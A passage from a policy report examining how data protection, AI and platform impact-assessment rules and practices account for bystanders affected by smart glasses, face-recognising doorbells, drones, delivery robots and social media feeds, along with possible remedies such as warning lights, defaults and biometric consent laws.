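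The commuter is then processing the personal data of anyone identifiable, whether by their face, distinctive clothing or name badge, or because she names them to the assistant. She chose to switch the glasses on and point them at the scene, so she is a controller, whatever Meta's role. She is therefore answerable to the people around her and needs a legal basis for processing their data.

The regulator considered two legal bases for recording bystanders, consent and legitimate interest. Consent requires bystanders to agree before the recording, knowing who is filming and why. A recording light that they easily miss does not tell them enough, so the wearer would have to announce the recording or wear a sign. Legitimate interest requires that the wearer has a genuine interest, that the processing is necessary to achieve it, and that the bystander's interests do not outweigh it. The regulator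 thinks that bystanders' interests will prevail in most everyday situations, because the glasses can film without anyone noticing. It makes a possible exception for blind and partially sighted wearers, who may need the glasses to find their way and whose cane or guide dog makes them easier to recognise, but it would still judge each case separately.

The regulator holds that the exemption cannot apply if the wearer has left Meta's AI training switched on, because the recordings then serve Meta's purposes as well as the wearer's. She and Meta become joint controllers, and neither is likely to have a valid legal basis for using bystanders' data. In 2025 a Cologne court allowed Meta to train AI on public posts, but those came from registered users who had published them and could object. A stranger recorded on a train has no account with Meta and no realistic chance to object in time.

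The regulator found no working face recognition in the glasses it tested. It said that if Meta switched the feature on, both the wearer and Meta would have to meet the GDPR's much stricter conditions for biometric data. An EU householder whose doorbell camera covers the street and recognises faces seems to be subject to those conditions already.

Two weeks later, the joint conference of Germany's data protection regulators similarly stated that users are liable when they film other people, according to heise online's *DSGVO-Falle Smart Glasses* (2026). The law firm Noerr disagrees. Its *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* argues that the exemption permits the purely private use of socially accepted cameras, at least under data protection law. Noerr also reports that the Hamburg commissioner had announced at the end of July that he intended to ban the glasses in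 public spaces, so he may have settled on his view before publishing his reasons.

The main question is whether a private purpose is enough for an exemption. Noerr's argument fits a tourist who photographs a square and keeps the picture. But Ryneš also had a private purpose, and he lost because of where his camera pointed. The EDPB takes a position between the two. It exempts a wearer who shares a video with one friend or uses the glasses for personal translation in a private context, but not one who posts to a public account or wears the glasses for professional or political activities. A canvasser wearing them on her round would therefore be a controller. The case of the commuter who asks about strangers and saves nothing still has to be judged individually.

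Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry's association, stresses the difference between recording a scene and only processing it for a moment. This difference affects how much harm a bystander suffers, but it matters less for whether the GDPR applies, because the law defines processing to include collecting and using data, however briefly.

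*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU governments support amendments that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training and remove an unconditional right to object. These changes would weaken Hamburg's conclusion about training, though perhaps not its conclusion about the wearer.

If Hamburg is right about the wearer, Article 35 applies to her too. Before switching the glasses on, she would have to consider whether her use of them is high-risk, and write a DPIA if it is. A commuter seems unlikely to do this. Bystanders would also have to send her their requests for access or deletion, much as Amazon tells people to contact the owner of the doorbell. The G7 data protection authorities' compendium on smart glasses, published by CNIL, notes that people who don't know about a recording will not try to use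 their rights over it.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The EU AI Act has some of the best wording for bystanders. Under Article 27, an organisation that writes a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) must list the categories of people and groups that its use of the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to each. The article does not limit these people to users or customers. The organisation must also describe how long and how often it will use the system, how humans will oversee it, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

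Very few organisations will have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act. The duty applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance, and only when the system they deploy is high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system can be high-risk because EU product-safety law covers it, or because it is intended for one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. Article 27 applies only to systems on the Annex III list, and excludes those for critical infrastructure.

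Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". A householder with a doorbell camera is therefore not a deployer. The Ryneš ruling held that the GDPR's household exemption does not cover a home camera that films public space, but the AI Act's exception does not depend on where the camera points, so the ruling does not help bystanders here.

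The duty has not started yet either. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems under product-safety law to 2 August 2028.

Annex III does include remote biometric identification, meaning systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Software that matches a courier's face with a library of 50 faces could fit this definition, although the Act's preamble describes systems that scan many people at once. If it does fit, a city's housing company that put a face-recognising doorbell on a block of flats would have to write a FRIA, because it provides a public service, and couriers would belong on its list of affected people. A homeowner next door could install the same model without writing a FRIA.

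Behavioural change probably counts as harm under the Act. The preamble says that harm can be immaterial, including psychological and societal harm. It also warns that live face recognition by police in public places may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from exercising their freedom of assembly. This describes a chilling effect without using the term, but the passage concerns the police, and the preamble creates no duties.

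How much this helps bystanders depends on how assessors read Article 27. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) describes one reading that protects rights only indirectly, in which the assessor imagines the situations where people will use the system and checks whether any of them would break a legal obligation. This check would miss an effect that breaks no obligation, such as a courier no longer resting on the step. The paper argues that assessors can also judge the effect on rights directly, and they could then consider effects like this one.

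The six-week period they also describe, in which stakeholders can comment on the assessment, was in the European Parliament's 2023 draft but is not in the final Article 27. The preamble only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the affected groups where appropriate, so a deployer can comply without speaking to any bystanders.

Article 27 also does not require anyone to combine assessments. Each deployer covers its own use and may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar use. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act for building its rules around separate AI systems and missing risks that come from how people use them. Their criticism concerns AI agents, but it also applies to a street where 30 owners have each installed a camera that seems harmless on its own.

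### Systemic risks of very large platforms

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the only one of the three EU rules that starts from society as a whole. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each must assess the systemic risks from the design or use of its service at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

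The platform must cover four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and non-discrimination; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. It must also consider how its recommender systems contribute to each.

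These rules apply whether or not the harmed person has an account. The refugees attacked in Müller and Schwarz's study would come under public security and non-discrimination. The shopkeeper whose customers have read a highly ranked attack on her is a harder case, because one customer being curt with her is not a systemic risk. She would count only as one of many people harmed in the same way by the same ranking formula. The preamble supports that approach, since it suggests that platforms consider how many people an effect could reach and how hard it would be to reverse. It also distinguishes users from groups that the service may affect, and recommends involving both.

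Changes in behaviour are central to several of the listed risks, since elections and civic debate consist of what people do and say. The preamble also mentions the silencing of speech, for instance through abusive complaints about someone's posts, but it does not distinguish people who go quiet on a platform from people who go quiet elsewhere because of the platform.

Each platform assesses its effects across the whole EU, so its assessment covers the service's combined effects. Some aggregation also happens across services, because Article 35 of the Digital Services Act (a different Article 35 from the GDPR's) requires a board of national regulators, working with the European Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks. No other EU assessment rule considered here has an equivalent. But the Act gives no method for deciding when many small effects amount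 to a systemic risk. The platform makes that judgment first, subject to a yearly independent audit.

### Frameworks that companies can choose to follow

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary, and any organisation that designs, sells or uses an AI system can follow it. Its definition of affected individuals and communities fits bystanders almost exactly, because it covers people whom a system affects "directly or indirectly" and who do not necessarily interact with it.

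Under NIST's framework, organisations should estimate the likelihood and size of each effect, good or bad, on individuals, groups, communities and society, using incident reports and feedback from outside the team that built the system. Its examples of harm include losses of civil liberties and damage to democratic participation, which would cover a chilling effect. Organisations should also consider ways of tracking risks that current techniques cannot measure well, and most of the effects on bystanders in the street studies and surveys fit that description. A company following the framework could add up the effects of every doorbell it has sold, but it could also leave these effects out and still say it uses the framework, because NIST does not check.

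ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment covers the benefits and harms of a system's intended uses and of other uses the organisation can foresee, including misuse. Harms spread across many people fit most naturally under effects on society, but the standard lets each organisation set its own thresholds for what is serious.

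Guidance of this kind creates no duty. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, comes closer to creating one, because it requires a process for assessing the effects of AI systems on people and societies, and auditors can certify companies against it. A manufacturer that wants the certificate therefore has to do some assessment. But someone choosing between two doorbells is unlikely to ask about certification, because it benefits the courier rather than the buyer.

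### Rules for governments

Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether to approve a benefit. The assessment is an online questionnaire whose score determines which of four impact levels applies. A system that scores 55% of the available points is at Level III (51% to 75%). If the department also earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the score is reduced by 15%, to about 47%, and the system drops to Level II, which has lighter requirements.

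The levels refer to effects on the rights, well-being and economic interests of individuals or communities, how long those effects last, and whether they are reversible. This wording could include bystanders, such as a visa applicant's family. But the questionnaire mostly concerns clients, the people whose cases the department decides. It also covers only one system at a time, and privately owned doorbells, drones and robots fall outside it because they make no administrative decisions.

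Some US cities' surveillance technology ordinances cover bystanders almost by definition, since the people a city watches are rarely its customers. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance requires a city department to report on how a technology could affect the public's civil liberties and civil rights. The elected Board of Supervisors must also approve a policy for its use, although voters relaxed the rules for the police in 2024. Seattle's ordinance defines surveillance partly by whether it is likely to raise concerns about freedom of speech or association, so a reviewer there has good reason to consider whether people will stop going to meetings the city can film.

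In these cities, a department must assess surveillance technology when it decides to buy or use it, and the assessment covers the department's whole use of the technology, not each device. The ordinances do not apply to private owners. San Francisco's can still reach consumer products, because it also applies when a department agrees to receive data regularly from somebody else's surveillance technology. A scheme like the one in Akron, where residents got free Ring doorbells and had to hand over video on request, would probably have needed a report in San Francisco, but an officer's request to a householder for one clip probably would not.

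### Four products under seven rules

The table covers four ordinary cases, each in a place where the rule applies: a doorbell with face recognition at a private house, a hobbyist's camera drone flying over a neighbourhood, a sidewalk robot in a delivery company's fleet, and the video feed of a very large social media platform.

| Rule | Doorbell | Drone | Delivery robot | Video feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
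| DPIA (GDPR) | Probably required of the owner if the camera covers the street, and of the manufacturer if it is a controller | Usually not required, as one hobbyist's flights are seldom high-risk | Required of the operator if the fleet films identifiable people on a large scale, but covers only effects of the filming | Required of the platform, but centred on people whose data it processes |
| FRIA (AI Act) | Not required, as the owner is not a deployer | Not required, for the same reason | Not required, as delivery is not on the Annex III list | Not required, as feeds are not on the list |
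| Article 34 (Digital Services Act) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Required, and covers non-users |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Canada's assessment | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| City surveillance ordinances | Only if a department buys it or regularly receives its footage | Only if a department uses it or regularly receives its footage | Only if a department regularly receives its footage | Does not apply |

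Four of the 28 combinations create a duty that covers the product as consumers and bystanders normally encounter it, three of them under the GDPR. None of the four requires anyone to consider the wheelchair user behind the robot.

Adding the words "including people who do not use the system" to all seven rules would not make an assessment mandatory in any case where it isn't already. Nearly every rule already leaves room for non-users, and several name them, so weak definitions are mostly not the problem. The rules cover behavioural change less clearly. It fits under freedom of speech, movement or assembly, but an assessor has to make that connection, and the clearest statements of it are in a preamble and a preliminary statement on glasses. Explicit wording would help where someone already has to do an assessment.

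For the doorbell, the main difficulty is who has the duty to assess its impact. The GDPR gives that duty to the owner, who sees five scans a day and cannot know what other doorbells do. The AI Act gives it to nobody, and deleting the exception for personal use from Article 3 would not change that, because Article 27 would still apply only to public services, lenders and insurers. The manufacturer could see the total across all its doorbells, but whether the GDPR obliges it to assess that total depends on whether it is a controller, which is unsettled.

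The drone shows the same difficulty more clearly. If the footage stays on the pilot's memory card, the manufacturer never handles it and is unlikely to be a controller. The pilot may be a controller, but her few flights are too minor to need a DPIA. So 10,000 hobbyists could together make a town's gardens much less private without anyone having had a duty to predict it.

The delivery robot is different because a single company runs the fleet, holds the data and already has to carry out a DPIA. But the DPIA is required by a law about personal data, which doesn't cover pedestrians having to give way to a robot, wait behind a stalled one or step off the kerb, however generously an assessor reads "rights and freedoms". The operator could therefore complete its DPIA honestly without mentioning the width of the pavement.

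The European Parliament proposed also treating the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk under the AI Act, but the final law dropped the idea. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act still covers these feeds better than any other rule covers the other products. Article 34 works less well for navigation services. Google Maps has been on the Commission's list of very large platforms since 2023, so Google has to assess its systemic risks every year. But the article's list of risks has no obvious place for traffic that an app sends down a side street, so residents would have to argue that the traffic damages public health.

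## What completed assessments say about bystanders

Most impact-assessment rules allow assessors to consider people who don't use the product. Whether a finished assessment covers them depends on the staff who write it. Research suggests that many AI developers know their product affects non-users, but few talk to them.

### Whom developers talk to

For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed 130 people who work on AI and then interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one system the respondent had worked on. About a third (32%) said the system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people in its development. Similarly, 28% said the system affected the general public, but only 4% (about five people) had involved the public in its development.

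Developers who expected their system to affect non-users were not significantly more likely than other developers to involve them. The comparison is between groups of only about 42 and 88 respondents, so it could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. The 11% share of respondents who involved non-users has a margin of error of about five points, so the practice was clearly uncommon in this group.

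Kallina and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to commercial incentives. The most common reason for consulting people was to understand their needs (58%), and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use, but only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. Typical end users took part in 58% of projects. Companies need these users to keep using the product, but a courier filmed by a Ring doorbell has no subscription to cancel. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One who had found serious risks to a vulnerable group said that managers would do a little "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers".

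Consultation also tended to come late, through prototype tests (42%) or usability tests (41%), when a team has usually decided what the product is for. A courier consulted at that stage could comment on the wording of a doorbell's alert, but probably not on whether the doorbell should scan her face.

Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies, supplied 99 of the 130 respondents. The researchers could not filter the panel for AI practitioners, so they relied on screening questions. Most participants were men in the UK, and they may not resemble the staff of companies that make doorbells or robots. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already cared about it, so the true share who involve non-users could be lower than 11%. The 32% may be too low, because a developer who has never thought about couriers would not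 report affecting them.

### What the forms bring to mind

A good impact assessment template might remind developers of people they have overlooked. Johnson and Heidari tested this in March 2023 with 38 students on an AI ethics course (*Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, 2023). Teams of three or four had one 80-minute class to complete one of three real templates, from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. They assessed an imaginary AI video agent that either held conversations on any subject or interviewed job applicants. Each student listed the most important issues before and after the exercise.

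Before the assessment, no students listed the product's effects on society or on people who would not use it directly. Afterwards several did, mostly naming job losses. Their new concerns also reflected the questions in the template they had used. Five students newly listed stereotyping, and all of them had used Microsoft's template, which asks about it. Several who had used the US template began to worry about children, whom only that template mentions.

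Johnson and Heidari had no group that simply discussed the product for the same length of time, and they ran no significance tests. Extra time to think could explain why students came up with more concerns, but it doesn't explain well why students with different forms came up with different ones. Each team had students playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and at least one representative of users, but no one playing a bystander.

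If assessors mostly find what a form asks about, they will give vague answers to vague questions about outsiders. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits found in 2021, which are collections of checklists, worksheets and software for developers. Some listed "direct and indirect stakeholders" or simply "everyone" as people to consider, but none of those explained how to identify particular people or involve them. A doorbell team using such a toolkit could write "visitors" without considering couriers and canvassers separately.

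*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) reports that compliance experts said templates often miss effects on people beyond direct users, and that practitioners struggled to define those effects. The paper presents a new template, filled in for an AI app that supports meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts found that the completed report covered the app's effects more broadly than a typical report. The study tested the finished report and did not measure whether assessors using the template notice more bystanders.

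*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) describes another template. Over several versions, its designers added reminders and examples to help users think of stakeholders. They also added a sentence distinguishing effects on society from risks to study participants, because users often confused the two.

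### What Google wrote about Maps

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish their risk assessments, so outsiders can check whether bystanders appear in them. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube from July 2024 to June 2025. Google assessed these services against 42 statements of possible harm. For each, it estimated the inherent risk (how severe and likely the harm would be without safeguards), then judged how well its safeguards work to determine the residual risk.

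In the report, Google says it aims to maximise the benefits of its services while "minimising potential negative externalities". It explicitly mentions non-users in the privacy section on Maps. Software blurs faces and licence plates in Street View, its street-level photographs, and people can ask for more blurring of their face, body, car or house whether or not they use Maps. This is better protection than the courier gets from Ring, because the blurring is automatic and covers everyone. But Google has blurred faces in Street View since 2008, so the assessment recorded an existing protection. The section gives no figures for how many faces the software misses or how many non-users ask for help.

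The rest of the Maps privacy section is about people who use the service or post on it, and the moderation section is mostly about fake reviews and other misleading content. Neither covers traffic that Google's directions send down residential streets. Google groups its 42 risk statements under nine headings, from illegal content to public health, none of which is an obvious place for traffic. It does list encouraging sustainable travel among the year's highlights for Maps, so it recognises that the app changes how people travel, at least when the change is beneficial.

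Other bystanders appear in the assessment without being called bystanders. In 2020, Google banned Play store apps that track another person, even with that person's consent, with exceptions for parents and employers. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's terms, this rule protects people regardless of consent. Google also stopped loan apps from reading borrowers' photos and contacts, which protects friends and relatives who never applied for a loan. Both policies show that a company can protect outsiders when it recognises a specific abuse. The tracking ban predates the Digital Services Act, so the assessment can't have caused it either.

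Overall, Google concluded that its existing measures address the highest inherent risks and fit its services well. Its auditors recommended some changes on both main parts of Article 34, and Google responded in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025).

### Social media reports

ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) covers the reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from 2023 to 2025. ECNL, a civil society organisation, focused on fundamental rights and found that the later reports were easier to read but their content had not meaningfully improved. None covered all the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and none meaningfully assessed privacy. YouTube, for example, considered third parties' access to data but not its own profiling for advertising.

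ECNL also found that the platforms shared no information about their algorithms other than those for automated moderation, although Article 34 covers recommender systems too. A report about how quickly a platform removes illegal posts does not help the shopkeeper whose customers have read a highly ranked attack on her, if the post is legal and the harm comes from its ranking. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) similarly criticizes many assessments for concentrating on what users post and neglecting how the platform's design creates risk.

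The assessments do cover chilling effects, but mainly those on users. Meta's 2025 report on Facebook lists activity that "limits or discourages a user's freedom of expression" among the risks of its moderation. According to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, X mentions self-censorship by users who suffer abuse. Neither description covers someone who stops speaking at a town meeting because her neighbours might post about it online.

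The evidence in the reports has a similar bias, because much of it comes from people with accounts. X said that users appealed against about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels on posts and that it reversed 1% of the labels they appealed, from which it concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. For every 10,000 labels, that is 200 appeals and two reversals. These figures are weak evidence of whether the other 9,800 labels were accurate, and they don't cover harmful posts that X never labelled. ECNL wanted platforms to report how often harms had occurred, as well as how they might occur.

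Regulators have not prescribed a method. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of platform moderation during an election, covers eight platforms' reports and finds that only Facebook and Instagram, which share an owner, used the same approach. The choice of method matters especially for diffuse harm. Suppose a platform scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A severe but very unlikely violent attack scores 5 × 1 = 5, and so does a small nuisance that is certain to happen (1 × 5), whether it affects a thousand people or ten million. If staff judge severity by total harm instead of harm per person, the nuisance to ten million people might get a 4 for severity and score 20. X defines inherent risk as "a function of probability and severity", but ECNL found that it did not publish the criteria for its risk tiers, so readers can't tell whether small harms to many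 people could ever reach the top tier.

Platforms also tend to attribute harm to outside causes. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society organisations, compared the reports published in late 2025 with the previous set and found that platforms still blamed threats to elections and public debate largely on outside actors. The same pattern appears in the latest round of reports, some of which are not yet public. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), X acknowledged that AI makes it cheaper to produce fake intimate images, whose victims need not have an X account. But X mostly described this as a problem with images made elsewhere, although it is under investigation over images that its own chatbot, Grok, allegedly generated.

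Child safety is the main theme of the 2026 reports. The European Commission published detailed guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their procedures with them. Snapchat added new risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into crime. Assessors focused on what they had been specifically asked about, but the guidelines may not fully explain this focus, because public concern about children was already high.

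### Police cameras and doorbells

Assessments of cameras are harder to compare because the GDPR does not require a controller to publish a DPIA. A company that makes doorbells, camera glasses or delivery robots may have written a thorough assessment and kept it private. The lack of a public document does not prove that the company ignored bystanders, but it means outsiders cannot check.

South Wales Police wrote a DPIA for live facial recognition, which they began using in 2017. The cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, so nearly everyone they scan is a bystander. The police almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match. Ed Bridges, a campaigner who had been near the cameras while shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest, took the force to court. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that the DPIA was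 inadequate. It covered privacy, but it did not deal with the risks that arose because the force's policy left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

Bridges had also objected that the DPIA did not address freedom of expression and assembly, the rights under which a chilling effect would be considered. The court did not base its ruling on that point. National guidance for police on watchlists and camera locations followed in 2022. The lawsuit did more to change practice than the assessment, and it came after the force had already scanned large numbers of people.

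The Policing Project at New York University's law school audited Ring's dealings with the police and published the results in December 2021. Ring said it had made more than 100 changes in response. One was that police had to ask for residents' video in public posts on the Neighbors app instead of in private requests. This helped bystanders a little, because anyone with the app could now see what the police were asking for. The number of changes does not measure how people in front of the cameras fared. The changes were also not permanent, as Ring closed the request tool in 2024 and revived its police partnerships the following year. The audit came four years before Familiar Faces, so it has little bearing on the courier's faceprint.

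Government inventories can miss bystanders at an earlier stage. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) describes how US federal agencies themselves decide whether an AI system's outputs could significantly affect people's rights or safety. That decision determines whether they must answer questions about impact assessments, independent review and monitoring. An agency that overlooks bystanders at this point may never reach the questions that could have led it to consider them.

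### Why assessors find it hard

Even conscientious assessors have trouble predicting effects on people who are absent. A company's records mostly cover its customers. Ring could in principle count the faces its cameras scan, but it has no record of canvassers who crossed the road to avoid the cameras. Interviewing customers would not identify those canvassers either.

Assessors may also have to write before anyone knows how people will use the product. In the classroom study, students complained that a one-paragraph description of the product did not give them enough information, and some filled the gaps with assumptions. Real teams know more about their products, but Johnson and Heidari suspect they have similar difficulties at an early stage. One student noted that the quality of an assessment depends on the "reliability and creativity" of the team. For example, a team that included a former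 courier would probably think of couriers, whom another team using the same form might overlook.

One student who used Canada's points-based questionnaire wanted to see which alternative answers would lower the score. Showing this would help people understand the form, but it would also help departments choose answers for their effect on the score.

Asking more questions can just produce more text. Every report that ECNL reviewed was over 100 pages long. Meta described the risks of moderation on Facebook and Instagram in nearly identical words, listing the same six problems in the same order. The repetition is understandable because one company runs both services, but Meta didn't indicate there how often any of the problems occurred on either. TikTok claimed that its rate of proactive removals is a good sign, and ECNL found that claim on ten pages of one report. A company could likewise answer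 a new question about bystanders with a sentence acknowledging that its service may affect non-users.

Published reports may also be vaguer than the work behind them. Google removes confidential information before publishing its assessments. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) compares Snap's and YouTube's EU reports with internal documents from US lawsuits that show how the companies study their users' behaviour and weigh safety against growth. Those documents became public only through the lawsuits, and the risk of such disclosure gives companies a reason to be careful about what they write down. For example, a doorbell maker facing a class action over faceprints has little to gain from publishing an estimate of how many strangers its cameras have scanned.

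## Ways to account for bystanders, and how well they work

A company can protect bystanders without knowing how many its cameras have scanned, by fitting a warning light, scanning less or deleting data sooner. Governments can require consent, charge for the use of sidewalks, make companies pay for injuries or ban a product. All of these measures shift some of the burden from bystanders to buyers, companies or taxpayers, but few are backed by good evidence of how much they help bystanders.

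### Lights that warn people

A white light on the frame of Ray-Ban Meta glasses shows people nearby when the wearer is taking photographs or video. The light costs the manufacturer and the wearer very little, and a bystander who notices it can object or move away. Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Debatte um Smart Glasses* that Meta enlarged the light after the Irish data protection authority criticised the 2021 model, so regulators can get a design changed.

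Two German authorities have since tested newer models and disagree about whether people notice the light. Hamburg's data protection commissioner found it essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, according to PPC Land, and useful only to people who stand close and look straight at the frame. The light flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photograph. During video, it alternates between dim and bright on the first-generation glasses. On the second generation, it alternates between off and bright, which is somewhat easier to see. When the wearer asks the AI assistant about the surroundings, the light glows dimly on the first generation and stays off on the second.

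Germany's Federal Network Agency examined several models at different distances and in different lighting. It told Nicolaus that an uninvolved person could clearly recognise, even from five metres away, that the wearer was recording. The agency has not published its test and currently has no plans to. Its inspectors also knew to look for a light, unlike a commuter on a train.

The two authorities also answered different legal questions. The agency enforces a ban on recording devices disguised as everyday objects, so it only had to decide whether people can recognise the recording. The Hamburg authority asked whether the light gives bystanders the information that data protection law requires, and concluded in its report, which Reuter quotes, that the light does not. A bystander could see the light from five metres away and still not learn from it who is filming or why.

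A simple experiment could settle the factual part of the disagreement. Researchers would wear the glasses near people waiting for something else, at set distances, in sun and in shade, with the light on and the camera off. They would then ask those people whether they had noticed the light. With 100 people in each condition, the margin of error would be at most ten percentage points.

With a brighter light, more people would realise that a wearer was filming them, and in the step model, feeling watched leads people to hold back. But if people trusted the light, it would also show them when nobody was filming, which could make them hold back less. In a comment with almost 2,000 likes, under a lawyer's video of the current light, one person wrote that they no longer felt like going to the sauna because the light was so hard to see. A social media complaint doesn't prove that anyone stayed at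 home, but it suggests that an unreliable signal can worry people even when the camera is off.

### Defaults, narrower views and deletion

Ring's Familiar Faces is off by default, so doorbells whose owners never look at the settings don't scan bystanders' faces. If 10% of owners would turn such a feature on but 80% would leave it on, a courier who passes 50 compatible doorbells a day would be scanned by five if the feature were off by default and by 40 if it were on. Ring has not published the share of owners who turn the feature on, so nobody outside the company can say how much the default reduces scanning.

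Defaults can also change. When EFF, the digital rights group, asked Ring to promise that the feature would always stay off by default, Ring replied only that customers control whether to turn it on. Ring's current help page, *Familiar Faces*, explains that the app offers the feature when an owner sets up a new camera, and that one switch turns it on for all current and future devices. With Meta's glasses, the default for AI training works against bystanders, because Meta uses the wearer's interactions unless the wearer objects. PPC Land reports that Meta also lets third parties object, but that the process is more cumbersome than the wearer's and does not work retroactively.

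Owners can also point a camera away from the street or narrow what it covers. A doorbell five metres from the sidewalk with a 150-degree field of view covers about 37 metres of sidewalk, so a pedestrian is in view for roughly 27 seconds. With a 90-degree field of view, it covers ten metres, and she is in view for about seven seconds. But the owner loses footage that may be useful. František Ryneš, the Czech homeowner, might not have recorded the people who broke his windows if his camera had covered only his own property. A narrower view also doesn't keep couriers off camera, because they have to come to the door.

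Owners would give up less if the software recognised faces only at shorter distances, because they could keep the wide picture. Ring now lists several 1080p cameras as compatible with Familiar Faces, and these recognise people at around 6 feet, compared with 9 to 13 feet for the sharper cameras. The shorter range results from the lower resolution, but Ring still considers the feature worth selling at 6 feet. If Ring applied that limit to every model, its cameras would scan the faces of fewer passers-by on streets where the front doors open onto the sidewalk.

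Deletion periods help occasional visitors more than regular ones, because Ring restarts its 30-day clock each time it recognizes a face. If the 30 days ran from the first scan, Ring would have to delete a weekly courier's file and start a new one about once a month. If Ring deleted unmatched faces immediately, it would have no file on the courier. South Wales Police did almost exactly this with the faces of people who weren't on its watchlist, so it is technically possible on a large scale. With immediate deletion, owners could no longer name a face days after a visit, and the software would still scan everyone.

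Opt-outs leave the product unchanged for everyone who doesn't mind it, but face recognition software can't permanently leave someone out without keeping her faceprint to recognise her. If a householder deletes a courier's profile at her request, the software will add her to the library as a new face on her next visit. Ring warns owners that deleting a profile does not stop the camera from detecting the person again. A national opt-out list would be worse, since it would put the faces of the people who most object to scanning in one database and check visitors against it at every door.

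Companies could avoid this problem by basing the opt-out on something other than a face. Amazon owns Ring and plans its drivers' stops, so it could suspend face matching at a door for the minute or two when a driver is due. Amazon would lose little, although the camera would also fail to recognise anyone else who arrived then. This would not help canvassers, because Ring has no schedule of their visits.

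### Consent laws for biometric data

Laws that require companies to get people's consent before collecting a faceprint have had the clearest effect of any remedy, because manufacturers have withheld facial recognition instead of looking for a way to ask. Ring withholds Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas, Portland and Quebec. Google offers its Nest version in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, and names Illinois as the only exception. Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* says the company disabled the feature there "as a precaution".

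Neither product can easily comply with a strict consent rule, because each has to scan everyone to recognise the few who have agreed. Ring doesn't offer the feature in Illinois or Texas, which EFF takes as a strong sign that it could not survive legal scrutiny there. That is plausible, but a company may also give up something lawful because defending it in court costs too much, as Schauer argues speakers do.

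The size of the penalty seems to matter more than the wording of the law. Illinois lets individuals sue for $1,000 if a company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally, so a company that negligently scanned 100,000 people could owe $100 million. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, but Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a case over face recognition. By EFF's count, about 16 states require opt-in consent for processing sensitive data, but Ring mostly leaves compliance to its customers and offers face recognition in nearly all of the country.

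Amazon takes a similar approach in the United Kingdom, where the Ring app gives owners prompts and information about getting explicit consent from visitors. Owners still have to raise the awkward question themselves. No published figures show how many do, and Hermstrüwer and Dickert's experiment suggests that being asked could make some visitors more guarded.

Strict consent laws mostly burden residents who would have used doorbells that identify visitors. People who are blind or have dementia might benefit most from hearing who is at the door. The laws also affect other products. According to 9to5Google, Google does not offer its tool for editing photos by request, which relies on grouping pictures by face, in Texas or Illinois. People there lose a way to edit their family albums, though few bystanders would have objected to this use.

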